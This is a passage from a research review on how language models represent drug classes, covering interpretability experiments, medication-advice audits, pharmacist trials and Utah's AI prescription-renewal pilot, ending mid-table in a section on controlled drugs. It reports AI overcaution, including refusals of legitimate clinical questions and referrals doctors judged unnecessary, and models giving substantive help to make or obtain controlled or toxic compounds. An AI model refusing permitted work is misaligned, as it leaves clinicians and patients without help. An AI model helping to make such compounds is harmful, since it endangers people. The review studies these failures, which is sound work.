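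The early peak again falls where the wordings differ, which here is at the end of the drug names. In Khwaja and colleagues' study, the class names differed near the beginning, so the two results only appear to conflict.

However, wording alone does not explain why the effect at the last token of the drug name peaks at layer 4. If each affix were a single token, copying it before the first layer would restore the whole name, and copying it at later layers should do no better. Probably the affixes often span several tokens, and attention has gathered their information at the last one by layer 4. A model would have to do something like this to recognise -cillin when it is split across tokens. The peak in the late layers at the end of the prompt then shows the information reaching the position where the model produces its answer.

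Mo and colleagues also copied activations from real names. For affix-dependent drugs, an invented name with the same affix restored almost as much as the real name did, while for holistic drugs the real name restored more. This difference follows partly from how the researchers defined the two groups, but the patching also shows that the groups already differ in the early and middle layers, well before the model reaches an answer.

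In copies of OLMo saved throughout training, the real name of a holistic drug pointed to the right class much more strongly than an invented name with the same affix. OLMo therefore doesn't seem to have learned these drugs from their affixes first and added the details later.

### A direction for accepting or rejecting a name

The same researchers looked for a single direction in OLMo's activations that controls whether it accepts an invented drug. They used pairs of invented names that share a real affix, where the model chose the affix's definition for one name and "non-existent drug" for the other. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations at the last token of the two names, and u a direction of length 1. Their method, distributed alignment search, replaces h₁ with

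h₁ + u × (u · (h₂ − h₁))

This replaces the first drug name's value along u with the second's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Training adjusts u until the model answers the first question as it would have answered the second.

The swap worked best in layers 7 to 10 of 32, where it flipped the model's answer in about 45% of cases. Adding or subtracting the direction at a higher strength had more effect. On held-out names, steering at layer 8 changed the model's answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the names it had accepted, and to the affix's definition for 76% of those it had rejected. Random directions and a direction trained at layer 23 had almost no effect. A simpler way to find a direction, taking the average difference between accepted and rejected names, flipped 30% of answers, compared with 76% for the trained direction.

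Mo and colleagues describe this direction as an axis of reliance on affixes. It can't represent a particular class such as the penicillins, because both names in every training pair had the same affix. When steering made the model accept a name, the model usually chose the definition that matched the name's affix over the two unrelated definitions. Information about the class must therefore be present even in the activations of names that the model rejects. The direction seems to determine whether the model uses this information, so it might equally represent whether a name looks like a real drug.

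A developer might want to use such a direction to stop a chatbot from accepting invented drugs. But the researchers steered only invented names, so steering might also make the model reject ampicillin, or a genuine new drug that it has rarely seen. Asking models to reason step by step had a mild version of this side effect, and a test on real drugs would show whether steering avoids it. The researchers also separated training from test names by stem, so a test name could share its affix with names used in training.

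### Known and unknown names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism for people's names. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a circuit that is on by default makes the model reply that it has too little information to answer. When a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names become active and inhibit this circuit. For an unknown name, such as "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model quite consistently claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess.

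The switch can also fail without any intervention. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the features for known names may still become active, and the model then gives a made-up answer. Something similar could happen with an invented drug name that has a real affix, such as dimicillin. If the familiar ending were enough to turn off the default, the model would answer with facts about real penicillins. Anthropic did not test drug names, so this is only a possible explanation for the answers that Mo and colleagues collected.

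In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that distinguish known from unknown names. Steering with them could make a chat model invent facts about unknown names or refuse to answer questions about known ones. The direction for unknown names also suppressed the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name, so it affects recall as well as the decision to reply. The same directions worked for athletes, films, songs and cities, so they may well work for drugs too.

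Another of Anthropic's experiments offers a way to test whether models use drug classes as a step in their reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and combined them with the fact that Austin is its capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model had evidently used the state to find the capital, rather than just memorising an answer about Dallas.

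Researchers could run a drug version of this test by asking a model for a common side effect of pravastatin, then replacing its features for statins with features for beta blockers. If the answer changed from muscle pain to a slow pulse, the model would be using the drug's class to reach its answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have memorised pravastatin's side effects separately. Neither Khwaja and colleagues nor Mo and colleagues ran this kind of test, so their studies don't show whether a model uses a real drug's class to work out its harms.

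However, a negative result would be hard to interpret. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. People also needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now several generations old, and newer models may process names differently.

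### Layer maps

Marinescu and colleagues tried to map which layers hold medical knowledge in five open models. They combined their clustering results with three other methods:

- **Weight saliency** measures how sensitive the model's error on a given answer is to small changes in each layer's weights.
- **Layer removal** skips one layer at a time, and GPT-4o rates the damage to the answer from 1 (none) to 10 (gibberish).
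- **Activation patching** here copies the output of one layer at a time.

The map places drugs in layers 15 to 45 of Llama3.3-70B's 80 layers. Because models differ in their number of layers, relative depth is the fair basis for comparison with the other studies.

| Study | Model | What the researchers studied | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khwaja and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Class name in the question | First 10 of 32 | 0–31% |
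| Mo and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Affix, at the end of the drug name | 2 to 10 of 32 | 6–31% |
| Marinescu and colleagues | Llama3.3-70B | Drugs, with four methods combined | 15 to 45 of 80 | 19–56% |

The map of Llama3.3-70B starts later and extends much deeper. For Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, most of Marinescu and colleagues' analyses point to the second half of the model.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. In their patching test for drugs, Marinescu and colleagues changed the disease and left the model to supply the drug. The clean prompt says that a patient has ADHD and asks for a common medication, with "Adderall" as the expected answer. The corrupted prompt changes the disease to depression and the expected answer to "Sertraline". This test traces how a model gets from a disease to a drug, whereas the other two studies trace how it reads a name that is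 already in the question. A model has to read the question before it can retrieve an answer, so it makes sense that retrieval extends into later layers. Mo and colleagues saw both stages in the same model, one at the drug name and the other at the end of the prompt. No single layer range therefore stores "drug knowledge", because the layers involved depend on the task and on which token the researchers examine.

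Another weakness of the maps is that the rules for choosing layers will usually pick some even if drug information is spread evenly through the model. For saliency, layer removal and patching, the researchers marked layers whose smoothed values were in the top quarter for that method. For clustering, they marked the stretch of layers where the silhouette score rose fastest.

Layer removal also cannot separate knowledge of drugs from general ability. The drug prompt asked about the side effects of metformin, and removing a layer that the model needs for writing grammatical sentences would damage the answer as much as removing one that contains facts about metformin. Gemma and MedGemma often gave severely degraded answers after losing a layer, while the other three models coped better. This difference is better evidence of how robust the models are than of where they store facts about drugs.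 Running the same test on a geography question would show how much of the damage was specific to medicine.

Marinescu and colleagues suggest using the maps to choose which layers to fine-tune, or which to change to remove medical biases. The maps differ so much between models that a developer could not safely apply one model's map to another.

### Unstable results for drug doses

The researchers also used patching to look for information about doses. In the clean prompt, a patient took 5 mg of amlodipine, a normal dose of this blood pressure drug, and the expected answer is "stable". In the corrupted prompt, the dose is 100 mg and the expected answer is "dead". The table gives the effect at each model's best layer.

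| Model | Patching effect |
|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 2.64 ± 1.36 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.92 ± 0.61 |
| MedGemma-27B | 1.71 ± 1.49 |
| Qwen-32B | 7.33 ± 12.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.23 ± 11.04 |

Effects normally lie between 0 and 1. An effect of 7.33 means the patch moved the answer more than seven times as far as changing the dose did. The likely cause is division by a very small number. If the logit difference were 0.5 for the clean prompt, 0.4 for the corrupted one and 1.1 after patching, the effect would be (1.1 − 0.4) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) = 7. Mo and colleagues avoided this by leaving out names that made little difference to the answer.

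If this explanation is right, some of the models hardly distinguished a normal dose from one 20 times as large, at least when they had to answer in one word. That would matter far more to anyone who might ask a chatbot about an overdose than which layer represents the dose. The logit differences for the two original prompts would show whether the explanation is right, without any patching.

The clustering results for doses are just as unclear. Marinescu and colleagues gave Llama3.3-70B 50 doses of potassium chloride, from a recommended 1,500 mg to a deadly 20,000 mg. The activations formed two groups in the early layers, but the groups did not match whether the model answered "alive" or "dead". The researchers write that they don't understand why.

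### Steering diagnoses

The strongest controlled study in this area is about diagnoses rather than drugs. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had labelled for billing. They grouped the main diagnoses into 17 broad ICD-9 chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each chapter, they compared the average sparse features of its notes with those of the other notes, and converted the difference into a direction in the model's activations.

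Eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families then had to choose the right chapter for a note. The researchers added the direction for the correct chapter at the final token of the prompt, trying every layer and several strengths. They chose the best combination on half of the notes and measured its effect on the other half, which prevents the choice of layer from inflating the result. They also designed four controls:

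- directions made after shuffling the chapter labels, to check whether the procedure finds a useful direction where no real concept exists
- the direction for a wrong chapter, to check whether any medical direction would help
- random directions of the same size, to measure the effect of disturbing the model
- the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct answer letter, to check whether steering just pushes the model towards a letter

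The chapter directions were almost unrelated to the directions for the answer letters, and adding the letter directions did not reproduce the effect. The comparison with random directions gave more mixed results across these six models.

| Model | Probability of the correct answer before steering | Change with the correct direction, in points | Change minus that of random directions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
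| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.6% | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, base version | 32.1% | +0.2 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, chat version | 55.3% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 48.3% | +0.6 | −0.3 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models causally use these directions. The evidence is good for the five Qwen models but weak for several Gemma models. In both 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models, the 95% interval for the effect includes zero. The base version's +3.3 arises because random directions lowered the probability by 3.2 points, not because the correct direction raised it. MedGemma-4B's result may be due to the sparse autoencoder, since the researchers had to use one trained on its parent model.

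The test also has two flaws. The notes included the discharge diagnosis, so a model could often find the answer in the text instead of inferring it from the patient's symptoms. And from the seventh option onwards, the code ranges in the prompt don't match the chapter names. For example, the prompt lists codes 390–459 as diseases of the sense organs, but in ICD-9 they cover circulatory disease. A model that had memorised the codes might therefore choose the wrong letter, which would leave more errors for steering to correct.

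In the study, sparse features could identify a note's chapter about equally well at almost any depth, but steering the Qwen models worked best about 60% to 85% of the way through. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering at the effective layers changed the probability of the right answer by up to 0.283, compared with 0.022 at other layers where the chapter was just as easy to read. Layer maps of where information is readable are therefore a poor guide to where a change will affect the answer. The late position also fits Mo and colleagues' finding that the final token of the prompt mattered most in later layers. The best layers in the Gemma models were much earlier, but steering there had too small an effect for their position to mean much.

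II-Medical-8B, a model with extra medical training, gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes, yet its activations separated the right chapter from the wrong ones more clearly than those of any other model tested. Steering raised the average probability of the correct answer from 6.2% to 13.5%. A probe alone would have made the model look ready for use, even though its answers showed almost no knowledge of the notes.

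In a more realistic test, three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes while the researchers steered every token towards the correct chapter. The published totals imply that steering corrected and spoiled the following numbers of answers.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses spoiled | Net gain per 100 notes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46 | 28 | 1.1 | 0.047 |
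| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 87 | 49 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B, chat version | 69 | 49 | 1.2 | 0.080 |

Random directions did not help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the diagnoses worse. This is good evidence that the directions carry medical content that affects free text as well as multiple-choice letters. The method is less convincing as a clinical tool, because the researchers steered towards the chapter they already knew to be correct, and even then steering made more than one right diagnosis wrong for every two it corrected.

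Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that a hospital often has similar information, because it knows which department is using the system. But a patient on a heart ward can also have pneumonia, and steering towards heart disease could make the model miss it. A plain instruction may work better than steering. When the researchers told ten of the models in the prompt that they were specialists in the right field, accuracy on the multiple-choice task rose by 2.9 to 11.2 points. These gains are not directly comparable with those from steering, because the tasks differ, but prompting doesn't require access to the model's activations.

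Researchers could apply the same design to drugs by replacing diagnoses with ATC groups and discharge summaries with medication records. For the wrong-direction control, they could steer the model from beta blockers towards calcium channel blockers when a patient with asthma asks about timolol. This should make the warning about asthma attacks less likely. If the warning still appeared, the model probably learned it as a fact about timolol rather than inferring it from the class.

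## Medication advice in clinics and consumer chatbots

Patients and clinicians already ask models about medicines, and in Utah an AI system helps to renew prescriptions. A class error here means that a model puts a drug in the wrong class, misses a danger that the drug shares with its class, or attributes to it a property that only related drugs have. Most studies of medication advice record whether the advice was right but not how the model arrived at it, so a class error could often explain a mistake, but the studies rarely show whether it did.

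### What models recommend to doctors, relatives and patients

The largest recent audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), covers psychiatric treatment. It used 19 short cases, each written in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a patient writing about themselves. Each version was followed by one of five questions: an open one ("What would you recommend for me?") or one about medicines, therapy, procedures or apps. Sending every combination three times to each of 41 models produced 35,055 answers. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated lists of treatments, including 139 psychiatric medicines, from −3 to +3 as a first choice for each case.

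The advice depended heavily on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant sold as Vyvanse, is the only drug with FDA approval for binge-eating disorder. The table shows how often the models recommended it for that condition.

| Who was asking | Open question | Question about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Caregiver | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

The models evidently associated the drug with the patient's description, since most of them recommended it when the question mentioned medicines, but they didn't recommend it otherwise. Part of the gap may come from how the cases were written, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis for all 17 conditions, the patient's for only seven, and the caregiver's for six.

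Holding back may also be sensible, because a patient who describes losing control while eating could have bulimia. Lisdexamfetamine carries significant risks in bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, and the models rated it below zero for all three. But a model with accurate information about stimulants could still recommend one to the wrong patient if it can't tell these conditions apart, which the audit did not test.

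The answers about benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are more reassuring. Of 541 answers that mentioned lorazepam, clonazepam or alprazolam for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. The models almost always applied the class effect, but these drugs are among the best known in psychiatry, so the result is weak evidence about rarer ones.

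Models often suggested the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone to clinicians for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but rated both slightly below zero as first choices. These results do not conflict, because in 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned the drugs, the models presented them as additions to another treatment or as options after a partial response. A cruder audit would have reported errors here, though there were probably none.

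Flathers and colleagues wrote no answer key because experts disagree about many of the treatments, so the audit can't show that any recommendation was a class error. It did find that a third of the answers to patients and caregivers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine used only its brand name, "Vyvanse". Someone who already took the drug under its generic name might not realise that the two were the same.

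The researchers sent single messages directly to the models. Consumer chatbots add their own instructions, safety filters and often web searches, so their users may see different advice.

### False claims in hospital notes

The cases in *Curbside Chatbots* were accurate, but medical records sometimes contain mistakes. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how models handle such mistakes in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they used real discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. One of the invented recommendations was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

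Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives the main results for 20 models. They accepted false information in about 32% of cases overall, almost 47% when it was in a hospital note and 9% when it came from Reddit. The most susceptible models accepted up to 63.6% of false claims, and OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible. Models also agreed more often when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. (Mount Sinai's release mentions nine models, but a journal commentary posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center also gives 20.)

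The researchers conclude that models judge a medical claim more by how it is written than by whether it is correct. The difference in results between hospital notes and Reddit posts is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the claims differed as well as the settings. Popular myths have often been rebutted online, so a model may have read the rebuttals in training, but the researchers had invented the recommendations in the hospital notes, so no rebuttals existed. Testing the same claim in both a discharge summary and a Reddit post would show whether the setting or the claim explains the difference.

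A false statement about a drug class could spread in the same way as the one about cold milk. If a discharge summary wrongly said that a patient with a penicillin allergy had since tolerated amoxicillin, a model might repeat it even though it can identify amoxicillin as a penicillin. The models that wrote misleading letters about Tylenol failed in a similar way.

### Checking prescriptions beside pharmacists

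Audits of a model's answers don't measure how people act on them. Two controlled crossover studies measured how well each pharmacist found prescribing errors with and without a model's help.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six pharmacists in Singapore 40 simulated cases based on errors from hospital records. The cases contained 91 errors, and the typical patient had 13 medication orders. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used 213 real prescriptions from a hospital in Shanghai, 62 of which senior pharmacists judged faulty. They ran Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on the hospital's own server and added text from the official drug labels to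 each prompt.

| Measure | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues: errors not correctly identified | 54% | 39% | 49% |
| Liu and colleagues: faulty prescriptions missed | 45% | 2% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues: sound prescriptions wrongly flagged | 6% | 3% | 10% |

In the Singapore study, the differences among the three arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The reported 32.6% improvement is relative, based on a rise in accuracy from 46% to 61%. Pharmacists with the model found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times as many as pharmacists alone.

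The exception was inappropriate doses, of which pharmacists identified 52% on their own but only 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues compare this with a study in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. The drop could also be chance, since the study had so few pharmacists, but a tool that helps overall can still make its users worse at catching one kind of error. Nothing in the results links the drop to drug classes.

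The Shanghai study found a much larger benefit. The pharmacists missed 28 of the 62 faulty prescriptions on their own and one with the model's help. Average review time also fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the model had already spent on each prescription. Both pharmacists had only one or two years of experience, so senior staff might gain less.

Of the 67 errors in the Shanghai sample, 51 were drugs that did not fit the recorded diagnosis, 11 were wrong doses and five were therapeutic duplications, in which a patient gets two drugs that do the same job. Pharmacists found one of the five duplications on their own and all five with the model. This is the most direct evidence in either study of a model helping with a class-related mistake, but with only five cases the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

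The sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions or confirmed contraindications, and the model had no information about allergies or earlier medicines. The fall in missed errors from 45% to 2% therefore does not show whether the system would stop a doctor from giving amoxicillin to someone with a penicillin allergy.

The model also made its own mistakes about interactions. Without the label text, it made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions. In 19 of these it gave wrong dosing advice, and in 16 it described interactions that were not on the drugs' labels. With the label text, it made false statements about only 10 prescriptions, but eight of those errors were about interactions. The false interactions could be class errors, in which the model transferred a warning from a related drug, but Liu and colleagues did not investigate where they came from.

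False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, because 29% of the sampled prescriptions were faulty and many clinics have a lower rate. If 50 of 1,000 prescriptions were faulty, the model alone would, at the study's rates, flag all 50 but also about 94 of the 950 sound ones, so only 35% of its alerts would be right. The pharmacists accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms and dismissed the other 10. By contrast, Ong and colleagues cite evidence that physicians override up to 95% of the safety alerts from older, rule-based software, mainly because so many are irrelevant.

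### Prescription renewals in Utah

In both trials a pharmacist made every decision. A programme in Utah is designed to remove that step for routine renewals. The company running it, Doctronic, joined the state's "regulatory sandbox", which can suspend certain rules while a company tests a new technology. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the programme works. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system handles requests alone unless its rules require a clinician.

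The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the Doctronic system to drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed and bars it from handling controlled substances or changing a treatment plan. About three months after the system launched in January 2026, doctors were still approving every request, and the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

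TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. The figures below are approximate, per 100 requests.

| What the AI system did | What the doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 6 |
| Referred the request to a doctor | Agreed that this was necessary | 19 |
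| Referred the request to a doctor | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

The doctors thus agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, but they based their judgement on information the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about an allergy or a new medicine, the doctor might have no reason to object, and the case would count as agreement. A stronger test would have a second doctor interview some of the same patients without seeing the system's notes.

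State data for January to September show that the AI system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah radio station KUER. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% for which the system had recommended renewal. The two figures probably count different things, since a recommendation that still needs a doctor's approval isn't a completed renewal. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

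Many of the objections concern missing information. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is also a chance to check for side effects, contraindications and new interactions. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Such access could matter more than better drug knowledge, because a system without it can't warn about an allergy that the patient forgot to mention, even if it correctly classifies every medicine on its list.

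The published results contain no example of a class error. They also don't divide disagreements by cause, so the cases where doctors wanted more information could include a few class errors.

### Poisoning after chatbot advice

No doctor reviews the answers consumer chatbots give. In 2025, doctors in Seattle published a case of bromide poisoning in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. The patient, a 60-year-old man, had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He came to hospital with paranoia and later developed hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

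Chloride and bromide belong to the same chemical family, the halides, and one can replace the other in some uses outside the body. Treating them as interchangeable in food would be a class error based on chemical structure. But the man may have asked about something other than food, or misread the answer, so the case does not establish what the model got wrong. A single case also cannot show how often such harm occurs.

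Flathers and colleagues note that developers restrict medical advice in their usage policies and remind users not to rely on chatbots for medical decisions. Yet in the audit, models recommended specific drugs in most answers to patients who asked about medicines for binge eating.

### Rules for decision-support software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must be intended for health professionals and must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on it. A tool that advises patients directly does not meet these conditions. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally puts medical software that informs treatment decisions in at least the second-lowest of its four risk classes. Both laws depend largely on the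 maker's intended use for the software, so general-purpose chatbots are hard to classify.

The Utah pilot needed a legal exception because state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A longer version of the story, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), adds that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme.

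TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who finds Doctronic's contract unclear about who is accountable if a prescribing error harms a patient. Mello also warns that once a system is in place, its maker may change it substantially without the scrutiny it first faced. An update could alter how a model handles a whole class of drugs, so a safety record from the first 250 requests might no longer apply.

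The American condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation is hard to apply to a language model, because the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. A model can offer reasons for any answer, but Mo and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned a drug's affix even when the affix alone would have been enough to produce the answer. A pharmacist can check a quotation from a drug label much more thoroughly than a model's account of its own reasoning.

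### How a class error could reach a patient

Suppose a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy and a doctor prescribes Augmentin, a brand that contains amoxicillin. To raise the alarm, a model has to complete four steps:

1. find the allergy in the record
2. recognise that Augmentin contains amoxicillin
3. connect amoxicillin with the penicillins
4. mention the danger in its answer

Only a failure at the third step is clearly a class error, but a failure at any step puts the patient at risk. The system in Shanghai could not complete the first step because it had no allergy data. The brand name "Augmentin" makes the second step harder because it lacks the affix -cillin. The models that wrote the Tylenol letters failed at the last step.

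Duplicate therapy can arise when two doctors prescribe for the same patient, or when the patient adds an over-the-counter medicine. Someone who takes naproxen for arthritis might ask a chatbot about ibuprofen for a headache. Both are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, and taking them together raises the risk of stomach bleeding. A model that treated them as unrelated painkillers could approve the combination. An audit that tested one drug at a time could easily miss this mistake, because each drug alone is a reasonable choice for pain.

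To catch a drug interaction, a model has to combine facts about two drugs, often from different classes. Utah's list includes medicines for both high blood pressure and asthma. If a patient took a beta blocker for blood pressure and later got an asthma inhaler from another doctor, renewing the beta blocker without asking about new medicines could be dangerous. The model could catch the problem only if someone told it about the inhaler and it then took into account how beta blockers affect the airways.

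None of the audits, trials or programme data described above documents a class error that reached a patient by one of these routes, but few were designed to find one. The Shanghai sample contained no drug interactions, *Curbside Chatbots* had no answer key, and the doctors in Utah worked from the information the system had collected.

### Would reading the model's activations have helped?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues, whose steering experiments concerned diagnoses, make the strongest case for internal audits. They argue that when a model is used as a medical device, testing its internals is as necessary as testing its answers. A model can encode the right answer but give a wrong one, and its stated reasoning can omit the features that determined its answer. Tests of answers alone may therefore miss a shortcut that works on the test cases, and they can't identify the cause of a failure.

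For example, a model might pass a hundred allergy questions because every penicillin in the test ended in -cillin. A test of the model's internal representations could show that it relied on this suffix and might therefore make mistakes with brand names that lack it. Such a test could also help developers choose a fix. If the model represents Augmentin as a penicillin but fails to mention the allergy, more pharmacology training is unlikely to help.

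In a blinded comparison, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the strength of the relevant diagnostic signal predicted which answers clinicians preferred. Agreement reached 76% for the pairs with the largest difference in signal, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even for these pairs, the signal pointed to the wrong answer about one time in four, so it would be useful for choosing answers to review but too unreliable to approve a prescription.

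Internal signals can also depend on the kind of text. For each group of diseases, the researchers took the ten sparse features that best identified its discharge notes. In the Qwen models, only two or three of the ten responded to a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". The researchers take this as evidence that the features respond to the clinical story and not just to a disease name. An auditor's alarm that works on full hospital notes might therefore miss a problem in a one-line prescription.

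Testers can get much of the same information without examining the model's activations. They can check whether it relies on affixes by replacing amoxicillin with Augmentin and seeing whether the warning disappears. They can check whether it can state a fact it fails to use by asking for that fact directly, as Chen and colleagues did. These tests work on commercial models, whose activations a hospital usually can't read, but nobody can try every combination of drugs, patients and wordings.

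Drug databases cover many of those combinations. The Shanghai system looked up each drug by its hospital code and added the matching label text to the prompt. If it found no match, it notified the pharmacist instead of having the model answer without the label. The naproxen example doesn't require a language model, since a program can check that both drugs are in the same ATC group.

Class codes alone would miss some risks. ATC classifies low-dose aspirin with the antithrombotics, so a program that compared groups would not catch that it adds to the bleeding risk of ibuprofen. Some people with an amoxicillin allergy also react to cefadroxil, an antibiotic that has a similar side chain but belongs to a neighbouring group. A good database includes such pairs because someone has listed them explicitly.

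Even a perfect database of maximum doses would not help a patient whose dose the model had misread. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, built a chatbot that links each drug name to its ATC entry and keeps FDA reports separate from patients' stories, so users can trace each claim to its source. They first tested nine models on extracting information from patients' posts. The best score was 0.969 out of 1 for drug names but only 0.751 for doses. The researchers have not yet tested whether the chatbot benefits patients.

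Official records can also be late. For the antidepressant sertraline, Yu and colleagues found that many side effects appeared in online posts hundreds of days before the corresponding date in the FDA's data. A system that accepted only official reports would have lacked this information in the meantime, although an early post does not show that the drug caused the symptom.

Reading activations would have helped little with the failures documented so far. It could not have supplied the missing allergy records in Shanghai or questioned patients in Utah, and attempts to trace drug doses inside models have given results too unstable to explain why pharmacists did worse on doses in Singapore. The most promising exception is the false discharge notes, where a probe for true and false drug claims might detect that a model represents a recommendation as false while repeating it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's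 probes worked on short, artificial sentences, but nobody has shown that they work on a hospital note.

A hospital spending money today would get more protection from complete records, a maintained interaction database and tests with varied drug names than from audits of a model's internals. Those audits could still be useful if they find errors that the other measures miss. Researchers could test this by running the database, the drug-name tests and the audit on the same prescriptions, including unfamiliar brands and drugs that differ from the rest of their class, and counting the dangerous errors that only the audit caught.

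## Misuse: controlled and toxic drugs, and the detection and removal of drug knowledge

The errors described so far would harm people seeking safe treatment, but accurate drug knowledge can also do harm if it helps someone make, sell or misuse a drug. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests and use separate programs to block others. Drug class is a poor sign of intent, because a question about opioids may come from a palliative nurse, a person at risk of suicide or a trafficker. The simplest rule, refusing all questions about dangerous classes, would treat these people alike.

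### Two questions about opioids

The question "Which of these medicines are opioids?" asks only for a drug class, but the risk of answering it depends on who is asking and why. A carer who wants to lock away a relative's pills needs the answer. If the user wrote ten minutes earlier that they wanted to die, a correct answer would point them to the most dangerous medicines they have. A trafficker sorting stolen stock could ask the same question.

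A palliative nurse who suspects a mistake in a prescription might ask a model, "What is a lethal dose of morphine?" The question looks alarming, but it is a safety check, and a refusal could put the patient in danger. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of medical models, lists a request to define morphine's lethal dose among its examples of legitimate questions that a model might refuse because of their wording. *CARES* (2025), a safety test, includes both harmless and harmful questions about the same drugs, such as how doctors taper patients off benzodiazepines and how an online community could spread ways to misuse them.

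A chatbot often lacks the context to tell whether a request is safe to answer, and it may not act on the context it has. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how models handle mental health crises, found that models often gave neutral, accurate answers to indirect requests for information with little assessment of risk, even though they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users and mental health professionals wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. A trafficker can lie in reply, but a person in distress may answer truthfully, and a nurse would need only a few seconds to respond.

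### How models answer questions about controlled drugs

In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) audited 22 recent models on 100 controlled or toxic compounds and 200 comparison compounds that had shown no activity in a standard set of toxicity tests. In separate conversations, they asked each model to identify a compound and to help make, prepare or obtain it. They labelled the answers by hand, and an answer could count as both a refusal and substantive help.

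| Answer | Controlled or toxic compounds | Comparison compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned legal or regulatory status when identifying the compound | 64.9% | 5.5% |
| Gave substantive help with making, preparing or obtaining it | 74.8% | 90.5% |
| Explicitly refused to help | 22.1% | 6.1% |

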